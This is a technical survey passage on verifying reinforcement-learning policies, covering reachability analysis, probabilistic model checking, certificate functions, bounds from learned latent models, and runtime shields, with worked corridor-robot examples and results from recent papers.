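Tree policies suit reachability analysis because every leaf names a single action. König and colleagues take advantage of this in VESPA, which alternates between verifying a tree and retraining it. They began with trees trained by SYMPOL for two standard tasks. In CartPole, a moving cart has to keep a pole upright. The state consists of four numbers: the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and rate of turning. The verifier starts with a box in which each number can be anything from −0.05 to 0.05, and repeats these steps:

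1. Cut every box along the tree's tests, so that each piece lies in one leaf and has one action.
2. Calculate a new box that contains every state the piece can lead to.
3. Drop any box that lies inside another with the same action.
4. Stop if a box reaches a state where the pole tilts by more than 12 degrees or the cart is too far from the centre.

Boxes match the tree's tests exactly, but they fit the physics only loosely because a box cannot represent two quantities rising and falling together. VESPA can also use zonotopes, which are flat-sided shapes symmetrical about their centre, such as slanted parallelograms. If the next state is a linear function of the present one, VESPA can move a zonotope forward without error. But cutting a zonotope along one of the tree's tests usually leaves a shape that is not a zonotope, so VESPA must enclose it in a larger one. König and colleagues used boxes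 for CartPole, where the trees often switch actions, and zonotopes for MountainCar, the task with the weak car on a hill, where position and speed are closely linked.

By the time a box crosses the limit, the policy can no longer prevent the failure, so training from there would help little. VESPA records the actions that led to each box and uses them to calculate the earlier states where the trouble developed, ten steps back in CartPole. Half of the new training episodes start from those states. The rest start from the usual ones, so that the policy retains what it has learned. VESPA then verifies the new tree and discards it if its proof covers fewer steps than before.

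For MountainCar, the specification was that the car must reach the goal within 200 steps. The researchers divided the starting positions into 16,384 narrow regions and traced each failure back to the start. At first, they could prove on average that the car would reach the goal from 55.7 percent of the regions. As a comparison, they ran the same loop for both tasks with only the usual starting states:

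| | Before | With counterexamples | Without counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole: average steps proved safe | 63.8 | At least 92.7 | At least 85.2 |
| CartPole: average return | 496 | 423 | 477 |
| MountainCar: runs proved safe | 0 of 60 | 53 of 60 | 46 of 60 |
| MountainCar: average return | 84 | 92 | 92 |

In CartPole, counterexamples clearly sped up progress. Two rounds of retraining with them brought the average to at least 85.1 steps, while the comparison loop needed ten rounds to get there. The final difference is harder to judge because the verifier ran out of memory in 40 of the 48 runs with counterexamples and 26 of the 48 without, which makes both averages lower bounds. No run ended with a proof for all 200 steps. In MountainCar, the comparison loop did nearly as well, so much of the benefit probably comes from repeatedly retraining and keeping only what the verifier approves.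 The CartPole policies also lost return, perhaps because retraining episodes ended after 200 steps while the return counts up to 500.

### A high return but a short proof

CartPole gives the agent one point for every step until it fails, so the return directly measures what the specification requires. Even so, a policy with a return close to the maximum of 500 may not be provably safe over many steps. König and colleagues checked six trees with average returns of at least 490, three from SYMPOL and three from VIPER, the method that copies a network into a tree. They could not prove any of the six safe for 200 steps, and for one the proof covered only 27 steps.

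Two of the VIPER trees failed before step 200 in real episodes. One of them failed from only 12 of 100 million random starting states, so a test of 1,000 episodes would have about a 0.01 percent chance of including such a start. All six trees are provably safe for ten steps, the length that Bastani and colleagues checked in their work on VIPER, so a proof of that length would also have missed the problem.

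The failed proofs for the other four trees may be false alarms, because over-approximation can produce an "unsafe" verdict. In CartPole, the calculated boxes were typically at most 0.02 percent too wide after one step. But a box that slightly overlaps a neighbouring leaf creates an extra piece with a different action, so the error builds up. In one check, the researchers cut the part of the starting box that had led to a violation into 16 smaller boxes. In 16 of 21 cases, they could then verify all the smaller boxes beyond the step of the original violation, so the number of steps proved safe partly reflects the verifier's limits. False alarms were rare in MountainCar, where 98.6 percent of the starting regions without a proof contained a simulated episode that missed the goal.

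### Calculating the probability of failure

The corridor's short route would always fail reachability analysis, since a fall is possible on the first trip. A certifier who accepts some risk needs to know how likely a fall is. Probabilistic model checking calculates this from a model that lists the states and the probabilities of moving between them.

An MDP leaves the choice of action open. Once we fix the policy, only one action remains in each state, and the MDP becomes a Markov chain, in which each state leads to others with fixed probabilities. We can then write one equation for each state that relates its probability of failure to those of the states that can follow it. If pₖ is the chance that the corridor robot falls at some point in its next k trips, then p₀ = 0 and

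pₖ = 0.05 + 0.95 pₖ₋₁.

This gives 0.05 for one trip, 0.0975 for two and 0.64 for twenty.

Probabilistic computation tree logic, or PCTL, can set limits on such probabilities. For example,

P≥0.99(¬fall U goal)

requires that the robot reaches the goal without falling first (U stands for "until") with a probability of at least 0.99. The long route meets this requirement, but the short route does not.

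Gross (2026), in *COOL-MC*, checked a neural network that plans the maintenance of three bridges over 20 years. Each bridge has a condition from 0 (failed) to 9 (excellent). Every year, the network chooses which bridges to repair or replace with a budget that renews every four years. The full MDP has 156,579 states and about 51 million transitions. Starting from the initial state, the tool, also called COOL-MC, runs the network on each new state and adds only the states that the chosen action can lead to, until there are no new states left. The resulting chain had 27,856 states and 227,468 transitions, and the whole check took 51 seconds. A network of this size, with four layers of 512 units, would be hard for many verifiers of single decisions to check, but COOL-MC only has to run it once for each state.

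The probability of a bridge failing within the 20 years was 3.55 percent, while the best possible policy would avoid failure entirely. The probability of using up the budget was about 1.2 in a million. A tester would need about 2.6 million simulated runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing that happen at least once.

Gross also gave the network a false date, so that it always acted as if it were in the last four years of the plan. The failure probability rose to 7.5 percent, which suggests that the network neglects maintenance towards the end, when any later collapse falls outside the plan. The 3.55 percent is therefore a poor guide to what happens after year 20.

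Model checking can also show that a policy fails even though most of its decisions are correct. In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026), Gross had language models write the weights of small policy networks directly, without RL. One network drove a taxi that had to complete two jobs and never carry a passenger while it had less than 4 units of fuel. The network chose an optimal action in only 37.9 percent of the states, but it met the requirement with probability 1 because its mistakes were in states that did not affect the result. After the language model edited the weights, the network chose an optimal action in 98.4 percent of the states but met the requirement with probability 0. Gross also checked six networks that were certain to complete two jobs. Two of them had no chance of completing a third, because they failed in states that the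 check for two jobs had not covered.

### Functions that keep the agent in bounds

A certificate is a function of the state that satisfies a condition throughout a region. This condition implies something about all of the agent's future behaviour, so a proof need not follow the agent step by step.

A barrier function h proves that the agent never leaves a safe set. Let C be the set of states where h(x) ≥ 0, chosen so that it contains no unsafe state. If the state changes at the rate f(x, π(x)) under the policy, the condition is

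∇h(x) · f(x, π(x)) ≥ −α h(x)

for every x in C and some constant α > 0. The left side is the rate at which h changes. The condition lets h fall while it is large, but less and less quickly as it approaches zero. At the edge of C, where h is zero, it cannot fall at all, so an agent that starts in C stays there. Suppose the corridor robot steers so that its offset x changes at the rate −x. Then h(x) = 4 − x² is a barrier function. It is negative beyond the edges at −2 and 2, and it changes at the rate −2x · (−x) = 2x², which is never negative.

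A Lyapunov function V proves that the agent settles at a target state. It is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, and it has to shrink by at least a fixed share κ at every step:

V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x),

where g(x) is the next state under the policy. This must hold throughout a region that the agent cannot leave. For the robot that halves its offset at each step, V(x) = x² works, because each step reduces it to a quarter of its previous value.

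For more complicated systems, researchers often train a neural network to serve as the certificate. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a common method, in which a search finds states that violate the condition and adds them to the training data. After training, a verifier has to prove the condition for all the states between the samples. It uses the same bounds and splitting as for single decisions, but applies them to a formula that combines the policy, the physics and the certificate.

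The region to check is usually the set of states where V is below some limit ρ. This set is often curved, but the verifier accepts only boxes, so Li and colleagues check a box that contains it. Every state in the box must either have V ≥ ρ or lead to another state in the box where V is sufficiently lower.

Barrier functions are harder to check because their condition contains the network's gradient. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) calculates linear bounds for the gradient as well. It checks control barrier functions, which require only that some permitted action keeps the agent in the safe set. Such a proof does not show that a particular policy will choose that action.

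Very close to the target, a verifier cannot easily confirm that V shrinks, because the decrease approaches zero. For example, when the corridor robot is 0.001 from the middle, V falls by only 0.00000075. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) therefore excludes a small area around the target from the check. Under some further conditions, the proof can still guarantee that the agent gets close to the target and stays close, but not that it converges to it.

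According to *Learning Regions of Attraction for Transverse Feedback Linearization under Controller Singularities* (2026), researchers have verified neural Lyapunov functions for systems with six to twelve state variables. Including the verifier's bounds in the training can make the proof easier. Li and colleagues report that, for a simulated drone moving in two dimensions, a model trained this way took a fifth as long to verify as one trained on counterexamples. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes a training method that needs no separate check, because the barrier function is valid once training has converged.

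### What the proofs need to know

These proofs all depend on a model of how the environment responds. Gross warns that the probabilities for the bridges are partly invented, so we can learn little about real bridges from the results. Small errors in a model can also have large effects over many steps. If the corridor robot's real chance of falling is 0.06 rather than 0.05, its risk over 20 trips is 71 percent rather than 64. Storm, the model checker inside COOL-MC, can work with ranges of probabilities, as Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026) explain in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*. For example, if the robot's chance of falling is between 0.04 and 0.06, its risk over 20 trips is between 56 and 71 percent.

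Researchers sometimes simplify the physics to make verification easier. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes problems about the stability of a neural controller for a drone. A small ReLU network trained to imitate the real equations models the drone's motion, so the verifiers don't have to handle trigonometric functions. A proof for this model applies to the real equations only if someone also proves how far the two can differ.

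The number of states is another obstacle. Adding a fourth bridge with ten possible conditions could make the maintenance model ten times larger, and would raise the number of repair combinations from 64 to 256. With a fixed policy, there is no choice between repairs, but the number of reachable states would still grow. COOL-MC also needs separate, countable states, so it can't directly handle the continuous positions and speeds of CartPole.

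COOL-MC also requires policies without memory. A robot that remembers whether it has seen a wet floor may act differently in the same place on different trips, so the model's states must include what it remembers. One remembered yes-or-no fact can double the number of states, and ten can multiply it by 1,024. The Sokoban agents studied by Bush and colleagues carry thousands of activations from one step to the next, too many to list every combination. Marzari and colleagues list a method for networks with memory based on finite-state controllers, which have a limited number of memory states, but rate it as only partly ready for use in RL.

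An agent needs memory mostly when it cannot observe the whole state. The bridge model avoids this problem by assuming that inspections reveal the bridges' true condition, although Gross notes that real inspectors' ratings of the same part can differ by several points.

Marzari and colleagues describe verifying several interacting agents as an open challenge. Two robots with 1,000 states each can have a million combined states. Each robot is also part of the other's environment, so retraining one may invalidate a proof about the other. A developer could avoid this by proving that the first robot is safe whatever the second one does, but this is often impossible because a second robot that can do anything could drive into the first.

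The methods treat rare events differently. Reachability analysis classifies a system as unsafe if any accident is possible, however unlikely. If the model allows gusts of wind of any strength, a drone can end up almost anywhere, so no useful proof is possible. Model checking accounts for how likely each event is, but only for events included in the model. If the engineers have not considered that a flood might wash away the ground under a bridge, the calculated risk of failure will not include it.

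## Can a policy be checked when no model of its environment exists?

Gross could calculate the risk of a bridge failing because the maintenance model listed every state and every transition probability. Developers often use RL because nobody can write such a list. For a robot, they may have only a simulator or the robot itself, and its positions and speeds vary continuously, so a model checker has no model to check.

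Delgrange and colleagues propose learning the missing model. A developer trains a policy with any RL method and records how it acts in the environment. Neural networks trained on these recordings learn a small model with a finite number of states, and a copy of the policy that can act in it. The developer checks the copy in the small model, and a mathematical bound limits how much the result can differ from the true result in the real environment.

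### A small model learned from recordings

The small model is called a latent model. Its central part is an encoder, φ, which turns each real state into a string of bits. For CartPole the string has nine bits, so there are 512 latent states. Three of the bits record whether the cart is too far out, whether the pole tilts too much and whether the episode has ended. These facts are called labels, and specifications refer to them. The method copies the labels directly into the string, so the encoder learns only the other six bits and can't merge a safe state with an unsafe one.

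Other networks learn the reward for each action in each latent state and the probabilities of the next latent state. The copied policy chooses its action based only on the latent state. If the real actions are continuous, such as the thrust of an engine, the copied policy chooses among a few latent actions, which another network translates into real ones.

As in ordinary distillation, the copy may reach states the original policy never visits. For two of their five tasks, the researchers therefore trained the original policy from random starting states, so it would act well in more states. They also let the copy choose half the actions at the start of the recording, and fewer as training went on.

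### When do two states behave alike?

A model with 512 states has to merge many real states. This does no harm if the merged states are bisimilar, meaning that an observer who sees only labels and rewards could never tell which of them the agent started from, whatever actions the agent then takes. For example, if the corridor robot's state includes the colour of the wall, which affects nothing, two states that differ only in this colour are bisimilar.

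Formally, a bisimulation is an equivalence relation between states. Any two related states s₁ and s₂ must meet three conditions for every action a and every class T of related states:

- ℓ(s₁) = ℓ(s₂), so they have the same labels
- R(s₁, a) = R(s₂, a), so they give the same reward
- P(T | s₁, a) = P(T | s₂, a), so they lead to each class with the same probability

The last condition means that the next states must also be related, and so must the states after them. To compare a real state with a latent one, we can treat the two models as a single large model.

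Learned models almost never meet this standard. If the robot falls with probability 0.05 in reality and 0.0501 in the model, the real and modelled states are not bisimilar. Researchers therefore use a bisimulation distance, which is zero for bisimilar states and otherwise equals the largest difference between the two states across a family of discounted quantities. One version of the distance uses labels and another uses rewards. The label version covers, for example, the discounted probability of failure, in which a failure after t steps counts as γᵗ instead of 1.

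### From one-step errors to a bound

Nobody can calculate this distance directly for an unknown environment, but the model's errors over single steps are easier to measure. Delgrange and colleagues define a reward loss and a transition loss:

L_R = E |R(s, a) − R̄(φ(s), a)|

L_P = E D(φP(· | s, a), P̄(· | φ(s), a))

A bar over a symbol means that it belongs to the latent model, and E is the average over the states and actions that occur when the copy runs in the real environment. φP gives the real probabilities of the next latent state, and P̄ gives the model's. D is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between these probabilities. If the robot falls with probability 0.05 in the real environment and 0.06 in the model, the probabilities of falling and of not falling each differ by 0.01, so D is ½(0.01 + 0.01) = 0.01.

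With rewards scaled to lie between −½ and ½, the average distance between a real state and its latent state has these limits:

label distance ≤ γL_P / (1 − γ)

reward distance ≤ L_R + γL_P K_R / (1 − γK_P)

K_R and K_P describe how much rewards and transition probabilities can differ between latent states, and both are computable from the model. The label distance bounds the error in a discounted probability, and the reward distance divided by 1 − γ bounds the error in the discounted return.

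These bounds are very sensitive to the transition loss, because an error in one step can affect every later one. At a discount factor of 0.99, the first formula multiplies the loss by 99, so a loss of 0.005 contributes 0.495. If the model checker reports a discounted failure probability of 0.03, the bound still allows a real value of about 0.5. At a discount factor of 0.9, the same loss contributes 0.045, but a failure 50 steps ahead has a weight of only 0.005.

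### Why the measured losses are so large

Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so at a discount factor of 0.99 the first bound is useless once the transition loss exceeds about 0.01. The losses Delgrange and colleagues measured were mostly between 0.2 and 0.6. They describe these values as upper limits on the distance, but their formula for the label distance multiplies the loss by γ/(1 − γ), which is more than 1 for any discount factor above one half.

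Part of the loss comes from the way they measure it. To find the real probabilities of the next state, one would have to repeat the same action from the same state many times, but a recording contains only one outcome. The researchers therefore use the average of

1 − P̄(φ(s′) | φ(s), a),

where s′ is the next state that actually occurred. On average this is never below the true loss, but it can be well above it. For a perfect model of the corridor's short route it gives 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095, although the true loss is zero.

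Merging states also causes real losses. Suppose the robot takes ten steps to cross a stretch of floor that the encoder maps to one latent state. The real robot always leaves on the tenth step, but the model can at best give it a 0.1 chance of leaving at every step. The loss is 0.1 in nine positions and 0.9 in the last, or 0.18 on average, which puts the bound at almost 18. But the discounted probability of reaching the end of the stretch differs by only about 0.04 on average between the robot and the model, so a latent model can be much more accurate than the bound guarantees.

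The losses are also estimates from a limited number of steps. Using Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, Delgrange and colleagues show that both estimates are within ε of their targets with probability at least 1 − δ after

ln(4/δ) / (2ε²)

steps. For an error of 0.01 and a confidence of 99.5 percent, this gives 33,424 steps, however large the network or the state space. But the bound multiplies the error by 99 as well, so fixing the bound itself to within 0.01 takes about 330 million steps. In its usual form, the inequality also assumes independent samples, whereas successive steps of one run tend to resemble each other.

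### Replacing the variational model

The first version of the method, VAE-MDP, trains its networks as a variational autoencoder, a standard way to compress data into a code and reconstruct it. In *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs*, Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2023) replaced VAE-MDP because its training objective contained only stand-ins for the two losses, so progress in training did not guarantee smaller losses. Its encoder also tended to collapse, giving every real state the same code. Preventing this required extra penalties, a special way of choosing training examples and two training phases.

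It also predicted each bit of the next latent state independently. If an action leads to the goal or to an unsafe state with probability ½ each, a model that predicts the "goal" and "unsafe" bits independently gives the agent a ¼ chance of being in both at once. The new version, WAE-MDP, predicts the bits one after another, so each can depend on the earlier ones.

WAE-MDP is named after the Wasserstein distance, the least movement needed to turn one probability distribution into another, counting both how much probability moves and how far. Training reduces this distance between the original policy's behaviour in the real environment and the copy's behaviour in the latent model. The objective now includes the reward and transition losses directly, and another term keeps the situations encountered under the copy similar to those encountered under the original. The 2023 paper also combines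 rewards and labels in a single bound on the average distance, (L_R + γL_P) / (1 − γ).

Delgrange and colleagues distilled policies for five standard control tasks up to ten times faster than before. The copies earned as much return as the originals, and sometimes more. The researchers suggest that copying can remove some of a policy's quirks, because the copy must act the same way in all states that share a code.

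They then used the latent models to calculate the discounted probability of failure. In CartPole, failure means that the cart goes too far or the pole tilts by more than 0.15 radians (about 9 degrees) before the episode ends. In MountainCar and in Acrobot, where a two-jointed arm must swing its tip upwards, it means not reaching the goal. The lander fails if the episode ends before it lands and shuts off its engines, and the pendulum fails if it ends the episode outside a safe range of angles. The fourth column below shows the label bound calculated from the measured losses.

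| Task | Latent states | Transition loss | Bound at γ = 0.99 | Discounted failure probability | Error in predicted return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 512 | 0.400 | 39.6 | 0.032 | 3.71 |
| MountainCar | 1,024 | 0.382 | 37.8 | 0 | 2.84 |
| Acrobot | 8,192 | 0.649 | 64.3 | 0.002 | 2.22 |
| Lunar landing | 16,384 | 0.131 | 13.0 | 0.070 | 0.04 |
| Pendulum | 8,192 | 0.540 | 53.4 | 0.035 | 4.33 |

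All of these bounds are far above 1, so they rule nothing out. The last column compares the discounted return that the model predicts for the copy with the average return in real runs, and the results are more encouraging, at least for lunar landing. This is a test result rather than a guarantee, and a model that predicts the return well can still be wrong about rare failures.

The discount also makes the failure probabilities easy to misread. If the lander's failures all came at step 200, each would count as only 0.134 of a failure, and a discounted probability of 0.070 would mean that the lander failed in 52 percent of episodes.

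Policies very sensitive to noise, such as those for simulated robots, took a lot of work to distil. Delgrange and colleagues think a failed distillation can still be useful, because it can show that the original policy is fragile.

### Agents that cannot see the whole state

An encoder that reads only the current observation will miss anything the agent has to remember. *The Wasserstein Believer* (Avalos, Delgrange and colleagues, 2023) extended the approach to such cases using beliefs, which are probability distributions over the states the agent might be in. The agent updates its belief after each observation. If the corridor robot's belief gives a wet floor a probability of 0.5, and its sensor is right 80 percent of the time, a reading of "wet" should raise that probability to 0.8.

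Updating the belief exactly requires a model of the environment and a sum over all its states. Avalos and colleagues learn the model with a WAE-MDP and train another network to approximate the update. The policy chooses its actions based on the resulting belief. The method requires the true state only during training, when a simulator can supply it.

The error bound now has extra terms for errors in the observations and beliefs, and again divides by 1 − γ. To make training easier, the researchers minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the learned and exact updates instead of the Wasserstein distance used in their theorems. They acknowledge that this gives guarantees only as the divergence approaches zero.

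In one test, the agent saw a series of playing cards and had to name the suit of the card from eight steps earlier. Of the three methods compared, only the one used by this agent showed such memory. The agent also did well in versions of CartPole and Space Invaders with hidden or noisy information. However, these experiments measured return, and Avalos and colleagues leave the formal verification of such policies to future work.

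### Crossing a building room by room

A learned model can also help to build a policy. In *Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Delgrange, Avni and colleagues (2024) studied an agent that has to cross a grid of rooms to reach a target while avoiding moving adversaries. When trained on the whole grid with deep Q-learning, the agent never learned to reach the target, even with extra rewards for getting closer.

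The agent learns one policy for each of the four exit directions and reuses these policies in every room. Each policy trains together with a latent model, so there is no separate copying step and the guarantee applies to the policy that RL trained. A planner uses the latent models to calculate how likely each policy is to get the agent out through the chosen door, then picks the best sequence of doors. The planner has to track which door the agent came in by, because the safest way out may depend on it.

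| Rooms | Lives | Runs that reached the target | Predicted discounted value | Observed discounted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 1 | 55% | 0.138 | 0.075 |
| 3 × 3 | 3 | 70% | 0.434 | 0.010 |
| 5 × 5 | 3 | 49% | 0.176 | 0.008 |
| 5 × 5 | 5 | 57% | 0.346 | 0.008 |
| 7 × 7 | 7 | 3% | 0.004 | 0.000006 |

The planner clearly worked in the smaller grids, using policies trained only in a grid of nine rooms. The paper describes the observed values as close to the predicted ones, but in four of the five rows the prediction is more than 20 times the observed value. Part of the gap probably comes from the discount, which lowers the value of longer trips. If 70 percent of runs succeed, an observed value of 0.010 would fit trips of about 420 steps, while the predicted 0.434 would fit trips of about 50. The latent models may therefore have badly underestimated how long the agent takes.

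The transition losses, between 0.48 and 0.78, are again too large for a useful bound. Combining rooms loosens the bound further, because the planner changes how often the agent uses each entrance to a room. If training covers the entrances the agent later uses, the bound multiplies the loss by the largest ratio between the entry probabilities in training and in use, raised to the power of the number of states. If one entrance is twice as likely in use as in training and there are 20 states, this factor is over a million. Delgrange and colleagues leave tighter bounds to future work.

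Nowé's later method with Deproost and Steckelmacher (2026) also groups states, by dividing the state space into Voronoi cells, but it is designed to produce a policy that people can read.

### What the guarantee requires

If the loss were small enough, the distillation methods would give a guarantee for the copy but not for the original network, so the developer would have to deploy the copy. The two policies could earn similar returns without being equally safe.

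The guarantee is also an average over the states that the copy visits. An average error of 0.01 could mean an error of 1 in one of every 100 visited states, and those states might be the dangerous ones. The certifier mostly wants to know the risk from the start of an episode. For this risk, the work on rooms gives a bound equal to the transition loss times the average episode length, divided by 1 − γ. If episodes average 200 steps and the discount factor γ is 0.99, a loss of 0.005 gives a bound of 100.

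The proofs assume that the environment is ergodic, which roughly means that the agent keeps returning to the same set of states. Tasks that restart after each episode meet this condition, but a task in which a robot can fall and break meets it only if someone repairs the robot and puts it back at the start.

The encoder must also preserve the labels. It can do this by copying them into the code, but someone must first supply a rule that labels every state correctly. In CartPole, the rule compares two numbers with fixed limits. A robot with a camera may need another neural network to decide whether a person is in its way, and the guarantee doesn't cover that network's mistakes.

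### Counting failures instead

A developer who can record the policy running could also count how often it fails. By the same inequality, about 30,000 independent episodes are enough to estimate the failure probability to within 0.01 with 99.5 percent confidence. At 200 steps each, that is 6 million steps, far fewer than the 330 million needed to estimate the latent model's bound to the same precision. Counting applies to the original policy, involves no discount and needs neither a copy nor an encoder. Both methods assume that the environment won't change after the test.

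According to Delgrange and colleagues, the strength of their approach is that it gives users a model on which they can check any property. Recorded episodes offer much of the same flexibility. To estimate the probabilities of 100 events from the same episodes, all to within 0.01, a tester needs about 53,000 episodes, less than twice as many as for one event at the same overall confidence.

The latent model has a clearer advantage for questions that recordings can't answer, such as whether the office robot will keep visiting both offices forever. Recordings of separate rooms also can't directly show how likely the agent is to cross a building it has never entered. The latent model gives estimates for such questions, and the developer can test those estimates by running the policy where possible.

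## Can unsafe actions be blocked while the agent runs?

A developer who can't prove that a policy is safe can still put a second program between the policy and the environment. This program, called a shield, checks each action before it takes effect and blocks those that are too risky. The shield's designer doesn't need to understand the policy or have access to its weights, but the shield does require a model of the parts of the environment that matter for safety.

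### The risk of an action

To build a shield, the designer marks some states as unsafe and chooses how many steps ahead, h, to measure risk. Let rₕ(s, a) be the probability of reaching an unsafe state within h steps if the agent takes action a in state s and only the safest actions after that. Let rₕ(s) be the risk if the agent also takes the safest action in s. A computer can calculate both from the MDP, starting from h = 1 and working upwards:

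rₕ(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) rₕ₋₁(s′)

rₕ(s) = minₐ rₕ(s, a)

The sum covers every possible next state s′. The risk is always 1 in an unsafe state, and r₀ is 0 everywhere else. The shield allows an action if its risk is no higher than a threshold ε.

In the corridor, the short route has a risk of 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0 = 0.05 and the long route has none. A threshold of 0.01 therefore blocks the short route, and the robot's expected return drops by 1.5 per trip, from 7.5 to 6. A shield lets the designer set the acceptable risk directly. Raising the fall penalty above 50 would also make the robot take the long route, but the designer would have to work out that number from the other rewards.

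### Ruling out every accident

The first shields for RL allowed no risk. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) treats the environment as an opponent that may do anything the model permits. A computer starts with the unsafe states and repeatedly adds every state from which the opponent can force the agent into the set, until there are no more to add. The shield then allows only actions that are certain to keep the agent out of this set.

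One example is a water tank that holds 100 litres. When its valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in every second, while up to 1 litre flows out. To limit wear, the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds at a time, and the tank must never overflow or run dry. The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because up to 6 litres could flow in before the valve may close again.

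In Seaquest, a shield made the submarine surface before it ran out of oxygen and stopped it from surfacing without divers while it still had enough oxygen. The agent was a deep Q-network that received only the screen, while the shield read the depth, oxygen and number of divers from the simulator. With the shield, the agent never broke either rule and performed about as well as without it.

This approach blocks an action even if the chance of an accident is one in a billion. If every action carries some risk, no such shield exists.

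### Running from ghosts

In Pac-Man, the ghosts' moves are partly random, so the player often can't avoid all risk. The shield that Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018) present in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* compares each action with the safest one available and allows it if

δ · r(s, a) ≤ r(s),

where δ is a number between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.5, for example, an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one. The agent always has at least one move left, however dangerous its position. But in the corridor, where the long route has no risk, this rule blocks the short route for every δ above 0.

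The researchers learned how ghosts move by observing them in small mazes. They left the dots out of the model because dots affect only the score. This reduced one maze from about 10⁵⁰ states to 10¹², which was still too many for a single calculation, so they looked only ten steps ahead and calculated the risk from each ghost separately. Separate calculations can understate the risk, since the best escape from one ghost may lead straight to another.

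They then trained simple Q-learning agents for 300 games in each maze:

| Maze | Ghosts | Average score without shield | Average score with shield | Games won without shield | Games won with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | −360 | 535 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | −196 | 254 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | −221 | −41 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | −129 | 340 | 0% | 0% |

The shield raised the score in every maze, but with three or four ghosts, looking ten steps ahead was not enough to keep the player from being surrounded. Building the shield took about ten minutes for the smallest maze and five and a half hours for the largest.

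### Small risks that add up

These risk calculations assume that the agent will take the safest actions from the next step on, but nothing makes it do so. With a threshold of 0.05, the shield in the corridor allows the short route on every trip, because each calculation assumes that the robot will take the long route on later trips. If the robot takes the short route 20 times, it has a 64 percent chance of falling at least once.

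Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give a similar example and accept this weakness. A shield could instead account for the risks the agent has already taken, but they consider this hard to compute and often too cautious. The calculation would be easy in the corridor. If the limit were 0.1 for all 20 trips together, the shield could allow the short route twice, for a total risk of 0.0975, and then block it.

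In general, though, no shield can guarantee such a limit and also leave every acceptable policy unchanged. Macák and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* with a small example. Suppose a robot enters a left or a right corridor, each with probability 0.5. In both, it can choose between a safe step and a step that certainly ends in a fall, and the limit on the risk of a fall is 0.5. A policy that falls in only one corridor meets the limit, but a policy that falls in both does not. When the robot is about to fall on the left, the shield has no information about what the robot would have done on the right. If the shield blocks the step, it may interfere with an acceptable policy. If it allows such steps in both corridors, a fall may be certain.

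The designer therefore has to choose where to allow the risk. Heck and colleagues start with a shield that allows only the safest actions, then go through recordings of the agent's choices one by one. They allow a choice if even the riskiest policy the shield would then permit stays within the limit.

They can also build the shield while the agent runs, but they must update it only between episodes. If they updated the shield in the two corridors at every step, it would allow the fall on the left when the robot goes left and the fall on the right when the robot goes right, so the robot would always fall.

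For a simulated delivery drone with a crash limit of 0.2, they compared several shields:

| Shield | Probability of a crash | Share of the agent's choices allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.240 | 100% |
| Only the safest actions | 0 | 20.7% |
| Limit on the extra risk of each step | 0.240 | 100% |
| Built from recordings | 0.200 | 65.6% |
| Built while running | 0.160 | 53.8% |
| Built from recordings, ignoring the past | 0.054 | 23.9% |

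The step-by-step limit never blocked anything here, so it missed the target. The shield built from recordings used all the permitted risk and interfered with about a third of the choices. It gained much less at stricter limits. At a limit of 0.05, it allowed 25.9 percent of choices, compared with 20.7 percent when only the safest actions were allowed.

### Shielding during training

A developer can use a shield from the first training episode or add it to a finished policy. An agent that learns by trial and error has to try actions whose results it can't yet predict, so a shield is especially useful during training on a physical robot.

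The shield can give the agent a list of allowed actions, or it can let the agent choose and replace the action if it is unsafe. In the second case, the learning algorithm can credit the reward to either the agent's choice or the replacement. Suppose the corridor robot picks the short route, the shield makes it take the long one, and it earns 6. If the algorithm credits the short route with the 6, the robot has no reason to stop choosing it, and it will start falling as soon as someone removes the shield. Könighofer and colleagues recommend crediting the action the agent carried out. Alshiekh and colleagues also consider punishing the rejected action, but point out that the final policy may still contain unsafe actions. The shield therefore has to stay on after training.

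Shields often speed up learning because the agent spends less time on failed attempts. In a demonstration by Könighofer and colleagues, a drone had to deliver a package past buildings in gusty wind. Without a shield, it learned to take the shortest and narrowest path. With shield thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05, it kept slightly further from the buildings, learned faster and earned more reward. With a threshold of 0, it flew all the way round a building and earned less reward. A strict shield can also slow learning because the agent finds out less about its environment.

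If the shield's rules never change, the shield and the environment together form a new MDP. Tabular Q-learning then keeps its convergence guarantee, but it converges to the best policy that the shield permits.

A shield added only after training works with any policy, but the policy may perform poorly when limited to the actions the shield still allows. For example, a corridor robot that rarely took the long route in training may not have learned to follow it well.

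### Explaining what the shield blocks

A shield is often a large table that lists the allowed actions for each state. An operator can look up that an action is forbidden, but not why. Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace the table with decision trees. They first sort the states by the risk of their actions:

| Type of state | Meaning | What the shield allows |
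|---|---|---|
| Safe | Every action is within the threshold | Every action |
| Critical | Some actions are within it and some are not | The actions within it |
| Dangerous | No action is within it, but nothing has gone wrong yet | Only the safest action |
| Unsafe | The agent has already violated the specification | Nothing |

The explanation then has three levels. Suppose a vehicle at position 3 is approaching an obstacle at position 7, and the operator asks why it may not keep its speed:

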